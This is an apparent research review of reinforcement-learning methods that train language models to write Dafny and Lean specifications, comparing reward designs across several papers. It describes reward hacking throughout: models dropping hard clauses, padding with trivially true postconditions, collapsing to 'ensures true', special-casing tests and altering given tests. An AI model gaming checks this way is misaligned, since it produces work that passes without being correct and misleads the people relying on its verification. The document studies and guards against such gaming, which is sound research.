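Yan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a method that searches a square grid for a cell marked 'p' and returns a row and column. The reference specification assumes that the grid contains a 'p'. It guarantees that the returned position lies inside the grid and that the cell there holds 'p'.

The model trained on verification alone kept a single postcondition, that r and c each lie between -1 and n - 1. This doesn't mention the mark, so a method that returned (-1, -1) for every grid would satisfy it, as would one that always returned the top left corner. The model also dropped the assumption that a 'p' exists, so its precondition allows more inputs than the reference does. All the lost strength was in the postcondition, where proving the missing clause would have required an invariant about what the search had found so far. Without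 a reward for strength, any risk of a failed proof is reason enough to leave such a clause out.

The model trained with the subset reward wrote two conditional clauses. If r and c are both -1, the first requires that no cell hold 'p'. If neither is -1, the second requires that the position lie inside the grid and its cell hold 'p'. The specification covers grids with no 'p', which the reference leaves out. Yan and colleagues call it strictly stronger than the reference, but the printed version is not, because it allows the answer (-1, 3), which triggers neither condition and which the reference rejects. The printed version also doesn't require every row to have n cells, so Dafny should report that the specification may read past the end of a row. The figure may have lost a line or two. The scores in the table don't depend on the figure, because they come from Dafny's own checks.

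Other specifications from verification-only training are long but empty. One constructor for a game board has fifteen postconditions, including `11 > 10` and `"abc" == "abc"`. A method that rearranges arithmetic expressions has clauses ending in `|| true` ("or true"), which no output can violate. Huang and colleagues' rule of giving zero to `ensures true` might miss most of these, and a measure of strength that counted clauses would reward them. The padding probably comes from fine-tuning, where the prompt included a request for the "strongest possible annotation" and the programs translated from Python have about 17 annotations each. A reward for acceptance then gives a model no reason to write fewer.

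Training with the subset reward changed how the model combined clauses. In one example, 128 attempts by the fine-tuned model each included some of the postconditions that Dafny could prove for the program, but none included all of them. After training with the subset reward, the model combined them in one specification, which an all-or-nothing reward should encourage.

### Did strength fall under the verification-only reward?

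In Yan and colleagues' table, the verification-only model has a higher SSR than the fine-tuned model at every size, by between 2.7 and 4.9 points, but their text says that the SSR keeps decreasing during training under the verification-only reward.

The SSR is a share of all outputs, so it can rise while the typical verified specification gets weaker. Dividing the SSR by the verification rate gives the share of verified outputs whose specification is at least as strong as the reference.

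| Size | Fine-tuned | Verification-only | Subset reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 54% | 22% | 46% |
| 1.5B | 53% | 31% | 56% |
| 3B | 55% | 36% | 60% |
| 7B | 52% | 34% | 64% |
| 14B | 54% | 40% | 64% |

The fine-tuned models are remarkably alike: a little over half of what they prove is as strong as the reference, whatever their size. Verification-only training cuts that share at every size. Its extra proofs are nearly all proofs of weaker specifications. The 14B model gained 29.7 points of verification rate over its fine-tuned version but only 3.1 points of SSR, so for every ten additional programs it verified, the number with a specification to match the reference rose by about one. At the other sizes the figure is one or less. With the subset reward it is about nine in ten at 14B and 7B, two in three at 3B and six in ten at 1.5B. (These are net figures, since a trained model can also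 fail on programs that the fine-tuned one verified.)

This settles the question of quality per proof, but not the claim about the SSR itself. The text and the table could both be right if the SSR first rose and then fell. Early in training, a model that gets better at invariants would start to verify strong specifications that had previously failed. Later it would learn that omitting clauses is a more reliable way to pass verification. The table's entry would then depend on which checkpoint the researchers used, and the paper does not identify it. Yan and colleagues report that the regularised runs with an entropy bonus collapse after about 100 steps, yet the table lists good scores for those runs, so at least those entries must come from before the collapse. If the researchers picked each run's best checkpoint by SSR, the table understates how far verification-only training eventually weakens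 specifications.

The gains are also small enough to be partly noise. The rate rose at all five sizes, but if the two rates at each size are independent, none of the increases reaches two standard errors. There is therefore good evidence that a reward for acceptance directs almost all improvement towards weak specifications, but much less evidence on whether it also removes strength that the model already had.

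### Removing the verification term

Yan and colleagues also trained a variant, mainly at 3B, with the syntax and subset rewards but no separate reward for verification. Its verification rate was modestly below that of their main, regularised model but still above that of the fine-tuned model. Its SSR was comparable to the main model's.

That result bears on whether the subset reward is gated on a successful proof. If an unproved specification could earn the reward, `ensures false` would earn it every time, and a model that gets no other reward for verification should drift towards such specifications until hardly anything verified. This did not happen with the variant, so either the subset reward depends in practice on a successful proof, or the model never came across the shortcut during training.

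If the gate exists, removing the verification term leaves an expected reward that is proportional to the SSR, apart from the credit for syntax, because the subset reward is all or nothing. By that calculation, this variant should have the highest SSR. Its SSR was only comparable to that of the full reward, which suggests that the verification term was not what limited strength there. More likely the limit was the model's ability to prove strong specifications. Removing the term may also have hurt early training, when a proof of a weak specification is often the only success in a group and verification credit at least encourages provable code.

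The runs cover only three settings, which reward verification alone, both verification and strength, or strength alone. The paper does not test a range of weights between these settings, so it cannot show whether gradually increasing the reward for strength would strengthen specifications gradually or in a jump, as on some of the curves in the calculation.

The variant differed most in novelty. For each program, Yan and colleagues pooled the postconditions from 128 attempts by the fine-tuned model. They had Dafny check whether a newly written postcondition excluded any output that the whole pool allowed, so rephrased or trivially true clauses would not count. Given 128 attempts per program, the main model wrote at least one novel postcondition for about 8% of programs, compared with more than 17% for the variant.

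A reward for verification discourages risky clauses, so the direction of this difference is expected. Its size is less certain. The check defined in the appendix compares logical content without testing whether the new postcondition is true of the code, so a false clause can count as novel by excluding many outputs. Since the variant verified less often, some of its additional novelty may come from clauses that the code doesn't satisfy.

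Yan and colleagues go further and claim that exploration is the underlying cause of the improvement in quality, citing correlations of 0.86 to 0.97 between the rate of novel specifications and the SSR. Each data point is a group of attempts. If the groups differ in size, as the accompanying plots suggest, both measures rise with the number of attempts, so they would correlate strongly whether or not novelty causes strength.

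### The effect of the entropy and drift terms

The paper's main results come from the regularised setting, so its comparisons with fine-tuned models reflect the effects of both the reward and the two additional terms. The first table above avoids this problem because its verification-only and subset reward runs both exclude those terms.

Adding the two regularisation terms to the subset reward made single attempts worse. At every model size, the verification rate fell by 1.6 to 13.4 points and the SSR by 1.4 to 8.6, with the largest losses at 1.5B. The losses were small at 14B, where the verification rate was 84.0% and the SSR was 53.9%. The regularised models beat the fine-tuned ones when each model got many attempts at each program and only the best one counted. Models trained with the drift penalty alone, or with neither term, could not surpass the best of 16 attempts by the fine-tuned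 model.

With the entropy bonus, the model also kept writing after finishing a complete program in about 80% of outputs, compared with about 1% after fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues conclude that the bonus can encourage surplus text instead of useful variety.

The measure of variety was how widely the postconditions spread once converted into numerical vectors. The spread was 5,700 for the fine-tuned model, 5,497 after verification-only training and 5,493 after training with the subset reward, so the choice of reward made almost no difference. Adding the entropy and drift regularisers to the subset reward raised the spread to 5,760, more than reversing the drop from training. No verification-only run with these regularisers is reported, so it remains unknown whether added randomness alone would slow the loss of clauses.

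These terms also make the figures of 17% and 8% harder to interpret. The appendix describes the variant without a verification term as unregularised when presenting training curves, but later reports the greatest spread of specifications for a run with no verification term and both regularisers. The direction of the effect does not depend on this detail, since Yan and colleagues report that novelty and spread both dropped when they restored the verification reward.

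### Programs with several methods

Yan and colleagues built a second test, DafnyComp, from programs in which methods call one another. They started with Python functions from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and kept those with one input, one output and fairly complex control flow. They then used Claude 4 to chain the functions into larger programs, translated these into Dafny piece by piece, and kept the ones that verified. The test consists of 300 of these verified programs. None of the training programs were made this way.

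The regularised 14B model verified 14.0% of the 300 programs at the first attempt (about 42), compared with 8.3% (about 25) for the fine-tuned 14B model and 2.7% (about 8) for the Claude model that had generated the training data. The regularised model's SSR was 63.8% higher than the fine-tuned model's. The improvement therefore carries over to unfamiliar programs, but the regularised model's success rate on them is far below the 84.0% it achieved on programs that resembled its training data.

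Comparing the verification-only model with the subset reward model on DafnyComp could show whether the incentive to drop clauses shrinks when callers' proofs depend on them. The results that Yan and colleagues highlight compare the regularised model with fine-tuning and off-the-shelf models, so they don't measure how much the strength reward contributes on these programs.

### How good the references are

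The SSR depends on reference specifications that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and that no person corrected one by one. Yan and colleagues chose this model because it converted 55 of 100 trial programs, more than any of the seven others they tried. The pipeline repaired each specification until the verifier accepted it, but no step in that loop tested for strength. This process selects for provability, so some of the references probably lost clauses during repair.

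Yan and colleagues examined 115 failed outputs from their 3B model after training with the subset reward. They classed 60 as weak, because the specifications required too little, and 51 as unverifiable, because Dafny could not prove them. Only 4 were still trivial, with empty specifications.

However, the "weak" class also includes cases where the comparison itself failed to parse, and the paper's own example is debatable. In that example, a method reads weather data, and the reference requires every value in the record to be at least -273.15. That number is absolute zero in degrees Celsius, which makes no sense as a limit on humidity or air pressure. The model instead required humidity and pressure not to be negative. The reference allows a humidity of -100 and the model's version does not, so the precondition check fails. Under the rules, the model assumed too much about the input, but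 most programmers would prefer its version.

Unneeded assumptions do weaken other outputs. In a separate trial on six small programs, the trained model annotated a method that divides 100 by a number x. It wrote an exact postcondition but also required that x divide 100 without remainder. The proof doesn't need this requirement, which excludes inputs such as 3 that the code handles correctly. The paper presents the example as a success, but it would have failed against a reference that only required x to be non-zero.

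Reference specifications written by people also have faults. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, cite an earlier analysis in which 10% of the expert specifications in one Dafny collection were found to be wrong, and their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. The conflict between specification strength and proof success also arose in their work without reinforcement learning. When they had Claude 4 write specifications that captured everything in a problem's description, these generally failed to verify, so they gave each problem a second, weaker specification that did verify.

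Their alternative needs no reference specification. After Dafny has proved the program against its specification, a short test program picks an arbitrary value, assumes that it satisfies the specification, calls the method and asserts that the result equals that value. Dafny must then prove the assertion. Because Dafny checks a method call using only the method's specification, the proof succeeds only if the specification allows just one output for each input. For a method that returns the larger of a and b, a postcondition requiring only that the result be at least a would fail this test.

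This removes the dependence on Claude's references, and a specification that merely beats a poor reference no longer gets full marks. But the test takes the precondition as given, so it would not detect a precondition that excludes valid inputs. Like the subset reward, it is all-or-nothing, but it is much harder to pass. About 7% of the full specifications that Zeng and colleagues obtained for the LeetCode problems passed it. At that rate, if the test were used as a reward with groups of four, most groups would contain no passing specification and so provide no signal about strength.

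## Experiments that measure strength with wrong outputs

An all-or-nothing test of strength doesn't reward a model for improving a specification that already passes, and it provides little feedback on one that nearly passes. SpecRL, which Huang and colleagues released in April 2026, replaces the pass-or-fail result with a count of the negative tests that a specification rejects. Its models start from the fine-tuned versions that Yan and colleagues released and do the same task, so the experiments compare the two strength rewards on an equal footing.

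Tests of this kind were first used to grade models. Lahiri describes earlier work by Endres and colleagues, who reused code-generation benchmarks to score postconditions that language models had written from informal descriptions. One score measured whether the postcondition held for the reference code on hidden tests, and the other, completeness, measured how strong it was. When such tests are used as a reward, a model can learn to exploit gaps that would make a grade only slightly wrong.

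### Building the negative tests

Huang and colleagues build the tests once, before training, so they can run the same tests on every candidate for a given program. They start from a working program and its existing specification. A pipeline collects inputs that exercise different parts of the program, along with the program's actual outputs. It also looks for inputs that the existing precondition excludes. A language model then changes each correct output into a wrong one, aiming for errors that the existing specification would still allow.

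Their example is a version of Max whose specification requires an array of more than one element and guarantees only that the result is not negative. One useful test pairs the input [3,1,2] with the wrong output 5, which the postcondition allows because 5 is not negative. Another pairs [5] with 3, which the specification allows because its precondition excludes arrays of one element. Pairing [3,1,2] with -7 would be little use, since the existing specification already rejects it and any stronger one would too.

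In a final step, a language model reads the specification, the tests and their results, and either judges the tests strong enough or lists what they miss, such as a boundary case or a branch of the code they never run. If it lists gaps, the pipeline generates a new set of tests with that list in the prompt and keeps whichever set the existing specification does worse on. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 handled this step, and DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, handled the other steps that needed a language model.

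This makes the tests hard and lopsided. They mostly cover what the existing specification misses and less of what it gets right, so a model may be able to drop one of the original guarantees with little penalty.

Running the tests as ordinary code took just under a second per program in a sample of ten. Huang and colleagues also tried using Dafny to prove that a specification rejects each wrong output, which works even for clauses that cannot run. The proofs took about twice as long as the tests on five ordinary programs and 14 times as long, or 13.5 seconds each, on five programs made of several methods. The longer time is too slow for a training loop that scores many candidates.

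### The reward and its two zero rules

The reward is the gated one from the calculation. A program earns 0.05 if it is readable, 0.15 more if it compiles, and 0.30 more if it verifies. If it verifies, it also earns 0.50 times the share of negative tests rejected.

Regardless of these stages, an answer earns zero if it alters the task, assumes facts without proof, or contains a trivial annotation such as `ensures true` or `ensures x == x`.

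Huang and colleagues report that without the rule against trivial annotations, the model quickly collapsed into writing them. This can be explained by the stage rewards. An answer with `ensures true` is almost certain to verify and would earn 0.50. A complete specification earns 1.00 if the proof succeeds and 0.20 if it fails, so it has a higher expected reward only when the chance of a proof is above 37.5%. The fine-tuned models were well short of that, since only 18% to 28% of their outputs had matched the reference in Yan and colleagues' evaluation on similar programs. Such a model earns more on average by writing `ensures true`, and the rule removes this local optimum.

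The collapse is also some evidence for the earlier calculation that a gate with these weights can favour an empty specification if the first clauses are hard to prove.

### When the reference comparison stops paying

Huang and colleagues' list-search example shows what a graded reward adds. Its method, findItem, searches a list and sets `found` to true or false. Of the eight negative tests, two have `found` as true when the item is not in the list, three have it as false when the item is in the first position, and three have it as false when the item is further along.

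The table shows how many tests of each type a specification rejects and the total reward if it verifies. The rewards are the author's own calculation, which assumes that the reference comparison is also worth 0.50. The last row is an added case.

| What the specification guarantees | False reports (2) | Missed in first place (3) | Missed later (3) | Reward with negative tests | Reward with reference comparison |
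|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Found" is true (reference) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| The same, and a match in first place is reported | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| The same, and a match anywhere is reported | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A match anywhere is reported, but "found" may be false | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The model trained with the reference comparison wrote the second specification, and the model trained with negative tests wrote the third. Under the reference comparison, the first three rows earn the same reward. A group of eight answers made up of any mixture of them gives no learning signal, so the model had no incentive to extend its clause from the first position to the rest. It also had no incentive to write the clause at all, since a copy of the reference would have earned full credit. The clause presumably arose by chance or from habits learned in fine-tuning.

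If a model usually writes the second specification and once writes the third, negative tests push it strongly towards the third. The proof must still be fairly reliable, because moving from five rejected tests to eight raises the expected reward only if the stronger specification verifies at least 77% as often as the weaker one. Under the reference comparison, the threshold is 100%.

The last row shows a weakness of counting rejected tests. This specification has lost the reference's only guarantee, yet it rejects six tests, one more than the specification that kept the guarantee and added to it. This is because six of the eight tests concern missed items and only two concern false reports. The pipeline produces this mix without anyone choosing it, and the mix acts as a second set of weights inside the strength term.

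### Results on programs with several methods

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on 4,396 programs. They trained each size twice, once with the negative tests in the last stage of the reward and once with a reference comparison like Yan and colleagues' in that stage. The first three stages and everything else stayed the same. They picked the checkpoint with the highest average reward on a separate set of 274 programs.

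They then tested the models on 232 programs from DafnyComp, which Yan and colleagues built from chains of functions that call one another. The training programs are simpler and typically need only one or two functions. Each model wrote eight answers per program, 1,856 in all.

The table gives averages over those answers, in percent. Completeness here means the share of negative tests rejected, and "Matches reference" is the SSR. The last column, the author's own calculation, is completeness divided by the share of answers that compile.

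| Size | Training | Compiles | Verified | Completeness | Matches reference | Completeness per compiling answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Fine-tuned | 60.08 | 1.19 | 16.73 | 0.00 | 27.8 |
| 0.5B | Reference comparison | 77.21 | 2.86 | 16.96 | 0.16 | 22.0 |
| 0.5B | Negative tests | 76.51 | 3.61 | 18.99 | 0.22 | 24.8 |
| 1.5B | Fine-tuned | 66.33 | 1.72 | 17.80 | 0.11 | 26.8 |
| 1.5B | Reference comparison | 77.96 | 3.07 | 19.51 | 0.43 | 25.0 |
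| 1.5B | Negative tests | 78.02 | 4.42 | 22.24 | 0.59 | 28.5 |
| 3B | Fine-tuned | 69.61 | 3.77 | 17.14 | 2.32 | 24.6 |
| 3B | Reference comparison | 78.45 | 6.63 | 17.82 | 2.59 | 22.7 |
| 3B | Negative tests | 79.58 | 8.03 | 22.69 | 3.45 | 28.5 |
| 7B | Fine-tuned | 67.03 | 5.44 | 18.15 | 2.93 | 27.1 |
| 7B | Reference comparison | 78.02 | 7.81 | 17.58 | 3.02 | 22.5 |
| 7B | Negative tests | 78.50 | 10.40 | 24.30 | 5.87 | 31.0 |

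At 7B, training with negative tests raised completeness by 33.9% and the verification rate by 91.2% relative to the fine-tuned model. Training with the reference comparison lowered completeness by 3.1% and raised the verification rate by 43.6%. The paper's headline gains, 26.46% in completeness and 49.96% in verification, are smaller because they come from scores over eight attempts. These are large relative changes to small numbers, since nine out of ten answers from even the best of these models failed verification. With eight attempts at each program, the fine-tuned 7B model produced at least one verified answer for 26 of the 232 programs, the model trained with the reference comparison for 33, and the model trained with negative tests for 39.

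Larger models also score low on these programs. Only 11.10% of GPT-5.1's answers verified, with a completeness of 19.60%. Qwen3-Max, a much larger relative of the trained models, scored 9.70% and 18.78%. Given eight attempts, GPT-5.1 pulled well ahead of the trained 7B model on verification, with 22.84% against 16.81%.

Negative tests lead the reference comparison in completeness, and the lead grows with model size, from 2.0 points at 0.5B to 6.7 at 7B. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the reference comparison quickly running out of things to reward. The findItem case fits that explanation, and a larger model would reach that point on more programs because it matches the reference more often. But the comparison also gives no signal about strength when none of a group's answers matches the reference, and the averages don't show which of the two cases was more common.

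Some of the lead also comes from how the measure was built. The pipeline selected negative tests that the existing specification fails, so a model that learns to reproduce such specifications should score badly on them. The SSR is a fairer check because it favours training with the reference comparison, yet training with negative tests still gives a higher SSR at every model size. At the two smallest sizes, the difference comes from a handful of answers. At 7B, 109 of the 1,856 answers matched the reference after training with negative tests, compared with 56 after training with the reference comparison and 54 before either. The 109 answers come from 21 programs and the 56 from 18, so the model trained with negative tests mostly succeeded more consistently on a similar number of programs.

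### What the completeness figure counts

To measure strength separately from proof, Huang and colleagues dropped the gate in the evaluation. Every answer that compiles gets a completeness score, whether or not Dafny can prove it, and an answer that does not compile gets zero. The resulting figure can therefore include credit for unproved answers.

Most of the measured strength comes from answers that failed verification, so nobody can rely on their specifications. The best 7B model verified 10.40% of its answers. Even if all of those rejected every negative test, they would account for only 10.4 of the 24.3 points of completeness, and the other 13.9 would come from answers that failed verification. For the fine-tuned 7B model, the same reasoning attributes at least 12.7 of its 18.2 points to such answers. The figures are therefore compatible with verified specifications becoming much stronger,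 staying the same, or becoming weaker.

Completeness also rises when a model learns to write valid Dafny, and training with either reward raised the share of answers that compile by about 10 to 17 points. The last column of the table removes this effect. By that measure, the reference comparison produced weaker specifications than fine-tuning at every size, while the negative tests produced stronger ones at three of the four sizes. The exception was 0.5B, where the negative tests scored 24.8% against 27.8% for fine-tuning. Roughly half of the 33.9% gain at 7B comes from more answers compiling, and the rest from each compiling answer rejecting more tests. This correction is rough because the newly compiling answers may belong to harder programs and lower the average.

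If the SSR counts only specifications that also verify, it gives a rough estimate of how many verified answers match the reference. Every SSR entry is lower than the corresponding verification rate, which is consistent with this assumption. Under it, 54% of the fine-tuned 7B model's verified answers matched the reference. Training with the reference comparison added 44 verified answers but only two matches, which reduced the share to 39%. Training with negative tests nearly doubled the number of verified answers, adding 92 along with 55 matches, and left the share almost unchanged at 56%. At 3B, the share fell even with negative tests, from 62% to 43%.

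The reference comparison did poorly, which is odd because it rewards exactly this kind of match. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, a similar reward greatly increased the number of matches on programs resembling the training data. The reference comparison may teach a model to reproduce the style of specification that Claude wrote for short programs, which is less useful on long chains.

### Taking out one reward at a time

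Huang and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model with one part of the reward removed. Without the strength term, the maximum reward is 0.50, which an answer earns if its program verifies. Without the verification stage, the model can't earn that stage's 0.30, and the strength reward no longer depends on verification, so any specification that compiles can earn it. The table also includes the run with the reference comparison and gives counts converted from the published percentages.

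| Reward (1.5B model) | Verified answers | Out of 1,856 | Programs verified at least once, out of 232 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned) | 1.72% | 32 | 10 | 17.80% |
| Full, with negative tests | 4.42% | 82 | 17 | 22.24% |
| No strength term | 4.15% | 77 | 16 | 19.11% |
| No verification stage | 1.56% | 29 | 6 | 29.42% |
| Full, with reference comparison | 3.07% | 57 | 13 | 19.51% |

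Removing the strength term lowered completeness from 22.24% to 19.11%. That is still above the fine-tuned model's 17.80%, more likely because more answers compiled than because a reward for acceptance alone strengthens specifications. Huang and colleagues note that the compile rate was similar in all the trained variants. If it was about 78% here, completeness per compiling answer was about 24.5%, a little below the fine-tuned model's 26.8%. This is weak evidence that training on acceptance removes a little of the strength a model already has, which Yan and colleagues' experiment had left uncertain.

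Removing the verification stage had a far larger effect. Completeness rose to 29.42%, the highest in any of these runs, and the verification rate fell below its level before training. Huang and colleagues conclude that these specifications may describe the programs better but are rarely provable. Some may also be false. The completeness score rewards a specification for rejecting wrong outputs and doesn't penalize it for rejecting right ones, so an untrue clause can raise the score as easily as a true clause that Dafny fails to prove.

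The model did not exploit this fully. If it had written `ensures false` in every answer, its completeness would have been close to the compile rate. Either the rule against trivial specifications caught such clauses or the model never produced them during training.

These runs establish that the parts matter, but they provide little evidence about how to weight them. The weights stay at 0.30 and 0.50 in every run that includes both, and the run without verification removes the reward for a proof and the gate together. A run that kept the gate but gave no separate reward for verification would correspond to the pure product in the calculation, which favours stronger specifications than these weights do.

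### Does strength help the proof?

Huang and colleagues found that the reward that produced the strongest provable specifications also produced the most proofs. They explain that a calling method relies on the specifications of the methods it calls.

The mechanism is real, and a short caller of Max demonstrates it:

```
method Tally(a: array<nat>, counts: array<nat>)
  requires a.Length > 0
  requires forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] < counts.Length
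  modifies counts
{
  var m := Max(a);
  counts[m] := counts[m] + 1;
}
```

Tally uses the largest element of `a` as a position in a second array. Dafny requires a proof that this position exists, even though Tally has no postcondition. Every element of `a` is a valid position, so the proof succeeds if Max guarantees that its result occurs in `a`. The weak specification guarantees only that the result is no smaller than any element, which allows an invalid position such as 100, so the program fails verification.

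Suppose Max verifies with probability $q$ when it includes the extra clause and always verifies without it. Suppose also that the caller verifies with probability $d$ if the clause is there and $c$ if it is missing. Under a reward for verification alone, the clause is worth writing when

$$q\,d > c.$$

For Tally, $c$ is zero, so the clause is worth including however hard it is to prove. For a caller that only prints the result, $c$ and $d$ are equal, so the clause only adds risk, as it would in a program with one method.

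The run without a strength term is the most direct test of how much that term contributed to the measured gains, since its model was rewarded for strong helper specifications only through the proofs they made possible. It verified 77 answers and 16 programs, compared with 82 and 17 under the full reward. Nearly all of the improvement over the fine-tuned model's 32 answers therefore occurred without the strength term, and the remaining difference of five answers could easily be due to chance.

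The case is stronger at 7B, where the negative tests led to 193 verified answers and the reference comparison to 145. But both rewards favor stronger specifications, so rewarding strength in one run and ignoring it in the other cannot explain the gap. The negative tests may have helped by producing stronger helper specifications. They may equally have helped because a graded reward gives useful feedback in more groups, or because practice with demanding postconditions makes a model better at finding invariants. The ablation covers only the 1.5B model, so there is no 7B run on acceptance alone to distinguish between these explanations.

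At 1.5B, the reference-comparison reward produced 57 verified answers, 20 fewer than a reward with no strength term. The difference amounts to three programs and could be noise, but Yan and colleagues also found losses on simpler programs. If calls between methods reliably made strength an advantage, this reward should have benefited too.

Even where the mechanism works, it only protects the clauses that some caller's proof depends on. The outermost method has no caller, so the model still has the full incentive to weaken that method's postconditions. A model that writes every specification in the program can also weaken the callers along with the helpers, until little remains to prove beyond Dafny's built-in checks. And since Dafny accepts or rejects the program as a whole, a clause that is hard to prove in one method puts the reward for all the others at risk. The trade-off now applies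 to the whole program instead of each method, and moderate strength may increase the reward while further strength still makes proofs more likely to fail.

The three trained variants at 1.5B loosely fit that shape. The number of verified answers rises slightly from 77 to 82 as completeness goes from 19.11% to 22.24%, then drops to 29 when completeness reaches 29.42%. That last model's specifications reject the most wrong outputs, on programs where callers stood to gain the most from them, but Dafny could prove fewer of its answers than before training.

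## Experiments that reward the specification without requiring a proof

When Huang and colleagues removed the verification stage from their reward, their model wrote specifications that rejected more wrong outputs but that Dafny could rarely prove. Other groups leave the program proof out of the reward on purpose, so a model has no reason to drop a clause because it is hard to prove. But something else then has to catch false specifications, and the model earns nothing extra for a specification that is practical to prove programs against.

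In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two openly available models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, to write specifications in Lean, a proof assistant, from programming problems stated in ordinary language. Dafny searches for much of a proof automatically, but in Lean a person or a model usually has to write it out, so producing a proof for every training attempt takes a lot of work.

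### Two postconditions for one problem

Each specification has a precondition and two versions of the postcondition. The declarative version defines which outputs are correct but not how to compute them. The executable version expresses the same condition in a form that Lean can run on a test.

One problem is to decide whether some run of at least two neighbouring numbers in a list adds up to a multiple of k. Under the declarative postcondition, the answer is true exactly when there are two positions and an integer n such that the numbers between the positions sum to n times k. SpecRL's training tests can't handle clauses that range over infinitely many values, such as all integers n, so the executable postcondition tries only positions within the list and tests whether k divides the sum.

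The complete Lean file also includes two theorems, one that the two postconditions agree on every valid input and one that a program satisfies the declarative postcondition. During training, both proofs are just `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

The tests typically include three valid inputs with their correct outputs, three invalid inputs, and three wrong outputs. The correct outputs rule out postconditions that no output can satisfy, such as `ensures false`, which the proof also ruled out in the Dafny experiments. Language models then judge what the tests can't check, such as whether the specification captures the problem and whether it describes the right answer or merely computes it.

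### The staged reward

An attempt earns 1 if it passes every stage; otherwise, it earns the value of the first stage it fails. The table shows each outcome's share of all specification attempts over each full run, including attempts to repair earlier failures.

| Outcome | Reward | 27B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed, or no code | 0 | 0.30% | 1.70% |
| Special-cases or copies the tests | 0 | 0.17% | 0.08% |
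| Returns a repair unchanged | 0 | 0.36% | 0.67% |
| Too few tests | 0.1 | 0.61% | 0.52% |
| Does not compile | 0.1 | 29.16% | 38.70% |
| Alters the given tests | 0.1 | 0.96% | 0.68% |
| Fails a test | 0.2 | 17.01% | 18.12% |
| Computes the answer instead of describing it | 0.1 | 7.67% | 8.46% |
| Judge gives no verdict | 0.3 | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| Fails the judges' check of overall quality | 0.4 | 17.18% | 10.95% |
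| Correct, but lists candidates (see below) | 0.4 | 1.89% | 2.14% |
| Passes every stage | 1 | 24.68% | 17.96% |

A specification that restates an algorithm earns 0.1, less than one that fails the tests, even though it has passed them. Wang and colleagues chose 0.1 by rescoring past attempts with different values. At 0.3, such specifications would have had a positive advantage in groups where no attempt passed, so training would have reinforced them. At 0.1, their average advantage was negative in every kind of group.

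Several rules close shortcuts that the stages would otherwise reward.

| Rule | Reward if broken | Shortcut it closes |
|---|---|---|
| A test counts only if it calls something the answer defines | 0.1 if too few remain | Adding tests that always pass, such as `#guard true` |
| The given tests must stay as they are | 0.1 | Changing an expected output to suit a wrong specification |
| Every test must be able to run | 0.1 | Collecting the 0.2 meant for a test that ran and failed |
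| No `sorry` outside the two theorems, and no `admit`, `axiom` or `native_decide` | 0.1 | Compiling without the checks that later stages assume |
| No special treatment of tested inputs, and no copying of the tests | 0 | Passing the tests without solving the problem |
| A repair must change something | 0 | Keeping the credit that the failed attempt had already earned |
| The specification must not replace the condition with an algorithm | 0.1 | Passing the tests by restating the computation |

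The ban on special treatment also covers preconditions that exclude a tested input, which would weaken the specification to avoid a hard case. For both models, under 0.2% of attempts special-cased or copied the tests. The models may have seldom tried these shortcuts, or the penalty may have stopped them from becoming more common.

### Groups in which nothing passes

After supervised fine-tuning, only 18.7% of the 27B model's first attempts at a specification were acceptable, and only 10.1% of the 9B model's. Both models then began reinforcement learning, which used groups of 16 attempts. Over the whole run, 37% of the 27B model's specification groups and 47% of the 9B model's contained no passing attempt. Under an all-or-nothing reward, every attempt within such a group would have received the same reward, and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

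The staged reward produced unequal rewards in 87.9% of these failing groups for the 27B model and 86.2% for the 9B model. Across all specification groups, it gave a signal in 91.6% and 91.3%, compared with 59.4% and 50.9% for an all-or-nothing reward. These comparisons rescored attempts the models made while training on the staged reward. No run used the all-or-nothing reward, so the effect on the finished models is unknown.

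Unequal rewards also don't guarantee that the model learns to write stronger specifications. If 15 attempts fail to compile and one compiles but fails a test, the update mostly teaches the model to write valid Lean. Standard GRPO would push towards that attempt as hard as towards a single fully correct one among 15 failures. Wang and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which preserves differences in reward size between groups. In this example, their method pushes nine times as hard towards the fully correct attempt as towards the one that only compiles (author's calculation).

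The effect of partial credit changed as the models improved. An "enumerative" specification states the right condition but applies it to a list of candidates that it builds itself, such as every sublist of the input. It earns 0.4, which is above the group average when few of the 16 attempts pass. Once three pass, its advantage turns negative. Among the 27B model's otherwise acceptable specifications, the enumerative share fell from 17.0% to 2.8% with no change to the reward.

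The same models also learned to write programs, and sometimes kept producing ones that earned only partial credit. A correct but slow program earned 0.5. Slow programs peaked at 67.4% of the 27B model's correct ones, then fell to 0.4% by the end as fast programs appeared in the same groups. The 9B model wrote fast programs less often and finished with 30.4% slow ones. Rewarding proved but weak specifications in Dafny could similarly help a model progress to stronger ones if it sometimes proves them, but a model that rarely does might keep writing weak ones.

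### What reinforcement learning added

The next table shows the effect of each kind of training separately. "Best of four" is the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts was acceptable. Wang and colleagues built AuXSpec-Test from 300 problems that they kept out of training. VERINA is the separate benchmark by Ye and colleagues, used here without test cases in the prompt.

| Model | Test | Original | Fine-tuned | After reinforcement learning |
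|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | AuXSpec-Test, first attempt | 0.2% | 10.1% | 58.6% |
| 9B | AuXSpec-Test, best of four | 0.7% | 24.3% | 82.7% |
| 9B | VERINA, best of four | 7.0% | 65.6% | 90.5% |
| 27B | AuXSpec-Test, first attempt | 4.5% | 18.7% | 65.7% |
| 27B | AuXSpec-Test, best of four | 14.3% | 40.7% | 84.3% |
| 27B | VERINA, best of four | 21.9% | 77.2% | 90.5% |

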